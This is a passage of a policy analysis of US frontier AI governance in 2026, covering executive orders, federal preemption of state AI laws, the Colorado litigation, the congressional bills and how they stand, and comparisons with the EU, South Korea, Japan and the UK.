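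Accountability is the weakest point of executive orders. The orders are public, but the letters and frameworks agencies use to carry them out may not be. By its own terms, the June order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so neither a developer nor the public could sue an agency merely for ignoring it. People harmed by an agency's actions can still sue under other laws, but courts may respond unevenly. Lin suspended part of the action against Anthropic within a month. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation. Congress can override an order by passing a law, but the president can veto the bill, so lawmakers would usually need two-thirds of both houses.

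## How executive orders and legislation fit together

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Presidents have used executive orders in four ways: to fill a gap while hoping for a law, to offer executive action in place of a law, to build up a practice that Congress could later adopt, and to try to remove laws they disliked.

### Filling a gap or standing in for a law

The reporting duty in President Biden's October 2023 order gave officials some information while they waited for Congress. The duty ended with the order on January 20, 2025, and California's SB 53 did not take effect until January 1, 2026. For the 346 days in between, no American rule specifically required frontier developers to report on catastrophic risks.

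Trump's June 2026 order fills another gap, which became clear in April with Anthropic's Mythos model. The government had no process for reviewing a model with strong hacking abilities, and Congress could hardly have created one in two months. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the order as a sharp change of course for an administration that had wanted fewer rules. Bullock expects the executive branch to keep handling dangerous models in a "haphazard, legally suspect, case-by-case" way unless Congress passes a statute.

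The accord of September 2026 is closer to a substitute for a law, given the preference for cooperation over regulation that Robles reported. The executive order issued the same day put no duties on developers, so the accord and the Super Intelligence Force have to serve in place of a statute. They cover much less than a statute would, since a statute would apply to every company that fits its definition, including ones not yet founded. A seventh company that trains a frontier model next year will have promised nothing under the accord.

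### A practice that a law could adopt

CAISI is the best example of an executive practice that could become law. The Commerce Department set it up without a vote in Congress, and it has survived a change of president. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) confirms that it has been renamed a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the bills in Congress mostly use the old name.

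A bill from Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat (S. 3952), would establish CAISI in statute and have it develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was more ambitious. It would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the centre pay technical experts more than the usual government salary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Bullock adds that the draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it power to write rules. Building on CAISI would be less risky for Congress than creating a new regulator, because CAISI has already tested dozens of models and developers are used to working with it.

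A statute would stop a president from abolishing CAISI unilaterally, but it would give the centre only limited protection. Congress would still have to appropriate the $100 million every year, and the administration would still choose the director and could still tell the staff to stop publishing.

### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, and the Federal Register printed it as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it Trump argued that 50 sets of state rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, and called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until Congress passed one, federal agencies were to act against the most onerous state laws:

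- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of onerous laws. The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- States on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money, the part not needed for building networks. Other agencies would consider similar conditions on their grants.
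- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that displaced conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides a state law that requires changes to truthful outputs.

Trump also told advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws, but not those on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. The administration produced a national legislative framework in March 2026, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) links to its campaign against state laws. Preemption would affect California most because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump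 executive order* (2025).

### Why an order cannot preempt state law

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The Constitution lists itself, federal statutes, and treaties as supreme over state law, but does not include presidential orders. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court required. Texas refused, and the Court sided with the state because Congress had not given the president power to override its rules.

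Every part of the December order therefore depends on a power that someone else holds. The task force has to convince a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law, which any company could also try to do. Its argument about interstate commerce has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs bred in cramped conditions, although nearly all the pork came from farms in other states.

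The FCC can preempt state law only within the powers Congress gave it. Those powers concern communication by wire and radio, and training a model is hard to describe as either. The FTC can issue a policy statement explaining how it reads a statute, but courts don't have to agree. Congress also controls the conditions on federal money, so the order withholds broadband funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

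The First Amendment argument is the most serious one against California's SB 53. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law, which made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and disinformation, because it found that the law probably compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. SB 53 also compels companies to publish documents. A court might well see a report on bioweapons tests as ordinary safety information about a product, but the question is open.

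### Results in Colorado and elsewhere

The administration's first target in court was Colorado's SB 205, an anti-discrimination law rather than a frontier law. Passed in 2024, it required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when they used AI to make decisions about jobs, loans or housing. xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument would not apply to SB 53, which does not address discrimination.

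Three days later a magistrate judge put enforcement on hold. xAI and the state's attorney general had agreed to this, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). The state will not enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI will not make that request until Colorado has finished its rules. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 189. It requires companies to tell people when AI materially influences an important decision and to give them a chance to have a human review it, but it drops the duty to prevent discriminatory results. SB 189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, though the agreed pause covers it too, according to LawFuel.

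The National Law Review attributes the rewrite partly to pressure from the Trump administration. That pressure probably sped up a change Colorado had already begun. The state had postponed the old law once, a working group that Polis convened in 2025 had recommended the new approach, and Polis had supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes. So the order's biggest success so far is the rewriting of a state law that the governor disliked, and no judge has ruled on whether that law was constitutional. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out the repealed Colorado law.

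In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. A judge was then considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The order's exception for child safety would not have stopped the department, because that exception limits only the bill Trump's advisers were to draft.

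The threat has not stopped other states. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum figures cited in *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (The News International, 2026). The bills have become narrower, but *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) attributes this to governors who vetoed or derailed broader bills they considered too hard on the industry. Illinois passed its frontier law seven months after the order. As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois.

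### Preemption in Congress

Congress can override state AI laws, which the order could not do. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation. The moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing", in Bullock's words. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

For three years, the June 2026 draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model and, as a concession to the states' defenders, imposed federal duties on frontier developers that state attorneys general could enforce. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and also displace a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data.

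The draft would have replaced some state rules with weaker ones. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas the draft allowed 15 days. CAISI's powers and the freeze on state laws would both have expired after three years. Unless Congress renewed the scheme, the states would have had to resume regulating just as the federal regulator lost its authority.

Nobody could be sure how many other laws the draft would displace, because its wording has no precedent in earlier statutes. Bullock expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice as well as what it claims to regulate. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down another California pork law, a ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because in practice it regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do. By the same reasoning, a state could not ban the sale of chatbots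 with a dangerous trait if the only way to comply was to retrain them. Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly displace Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps many laws that protect children from chatbots.

The July FRONTIER Act still aimed at uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to a summary quoted by Ripon Advance. In October, Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles, none of which concerns preemption of state law. The framework calls for enforceable federal safety standards and an independent audit to confirm that a model meets them before release, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

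By early December the idea had lost support. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act all leave stronger state laws in force, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Federal duties under these bills would set a minimum. If Congress required one audit a year and Illinois later required two, a developer would have to undergo two.

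### One national rule or many

Supporters of a single federal standard mostly talk about cost. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants one to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026), a Cato Institute commentary on Cantwell's framework, argues from experience with other digital technologies that such a patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

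The concern about differing state laws is serious for AI in general, because a small company that sells hiring software in 30 states may have to follow 30 different laws. The concern is much weaker for frontier models. Only three states have frontier laws, and these are similar and mainly burden large companies, though they could diverge once New York's new office starts writing rules.

Bullock gives a better reason for federal action. Judging the risks of frontier models takes technical staff, classified information and experience with complicated rules, and the federal government has far more of all three than Illinois does. This supports creating a federal regulator, but Congress can do that without preempting state laws. Bullock opposes the draft's broad preemption but would accept a narrower version, in which each federal duty replaces only the matching state duty.

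Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the June draft's attention to loss of control but said it did not justify taking away states' power to pass their own safeguards. EPIC, a privacy group, also defends that power.

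The opponents' best evidence is that Congress has passed no frontier laws while states have passed three, so a federal ceiling set in 2026 might stay the same while models improved. Bullock worries most about the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. A freeze would do less damage if Congress paired it with a regulator that could tighten the federal rules on its own, as the June draft partly did.

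Legislators also use preemption to bargain. Trahan accepted preemption and Obernolte accepted audits, each to win the other's support. Now that Trahan has dropped preemption, Obernolte is not formally on the bill, though the two are still talking.

### Where the bills stand, and what January may change

| Proposal | Effect on state frontier laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June draft (Obernolte and Trahan) | Displaces them for three years | Superseded by the July bill |
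| FRONTIER Act, July text | Sets uniform national standards | Introduced July 23; no House vote |
| Cantwell framework | Not among its principles | No bill text |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Leaves stronger laws in place | Put forward in November |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Leaves stronger laws in place | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Leaves stronger laws in place | Discussion draft |

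Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were then pressing for a vote on their testing bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Trahan and Beyer led a similar push in the House. Senate Majority Leader John Thune has said he is working on his own AI bill, without Senator Cantwell.

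All of these bills have little time left. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

They would do so in a very different Congress. WilmerHale's mid-November count gave the Democrats 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats. Cantwell could take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz, and Democratic leaders will decide which bills get a vote. A bill that leaves state laws in place will therefore get a hearing much more easily.

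The bill will still need Republican votes to become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so on these numbers the Democrats would need at least five Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of both houses, which means 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Preemption could easily return as a condition of those votes.

The new majority's committees can act sooner by subpoenaing documents, presumably including the secret framework for testing models. WilmerHale expects questions about how CAISI's mission, staff and independence have changed, and about how developers test their models. It also advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. Committees could use a company's promises in the White House accord against it at a hearing.

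Congress could also use the annual spending bills, which a president is reluctant to veto because doing so may shut down the government. Since 2014 these bills have barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. A similar clause could stop the AI Litigation Task Force without repealing the December order, though it too would need some Republican votes in the Senate.

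### How other governments have divided the work

The **European Union** passed a detailed statute, but the process was slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Commission could not fine the developers of these models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. So that the rules can keep up with the technology, the Act states the main duties and leaves much of the detail to the code of practice and Commission guidelines. Experts wrote the code in under a year, and the Commission can revise its guidelines without going back to parliament.

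A statute lasts longer than an executive order, but legislators can still amend it. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. The EU kept the original dates for the duties on general-purpose models.

**South Korea** moved faster by putting fewer decisions in the law itself. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act took effect 13 months later. It is a framework act, which sets out general duties and lets the government fill in the rest by decree. The government sets the compute threshold this way, so it can change the threshold without a new vote in the Assembly. The law should outlast a change of president, but its fines are so small that it may have little effect.

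Japan's AI Promotion Act, which its parliament passed in May 2025, created a headquarters under the prime minister to plan national AI policy. The Act asks companies to cooperate with the government's measures but contains no fines. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and can give companies guidance, which the government can adjust quickly. Japanese companies have long followed informal advice from ministries, so this approach may work better on them than on American developers, whose models matter more for catastrophic risk.

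**The United Kingdom** began with testing instead of legislation. The government created what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and within a few years the institute was producing some of the most detailed public evidence on what frontier models can do. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but as of early December 2026 the government does not appear to have introduced a bill. The institute has no legal right to examine a model, so no British law conflicted with the White House's September request to withhold new models from the institute. A right of access would help, although a developer could avoid it by not offering the model in Britain.
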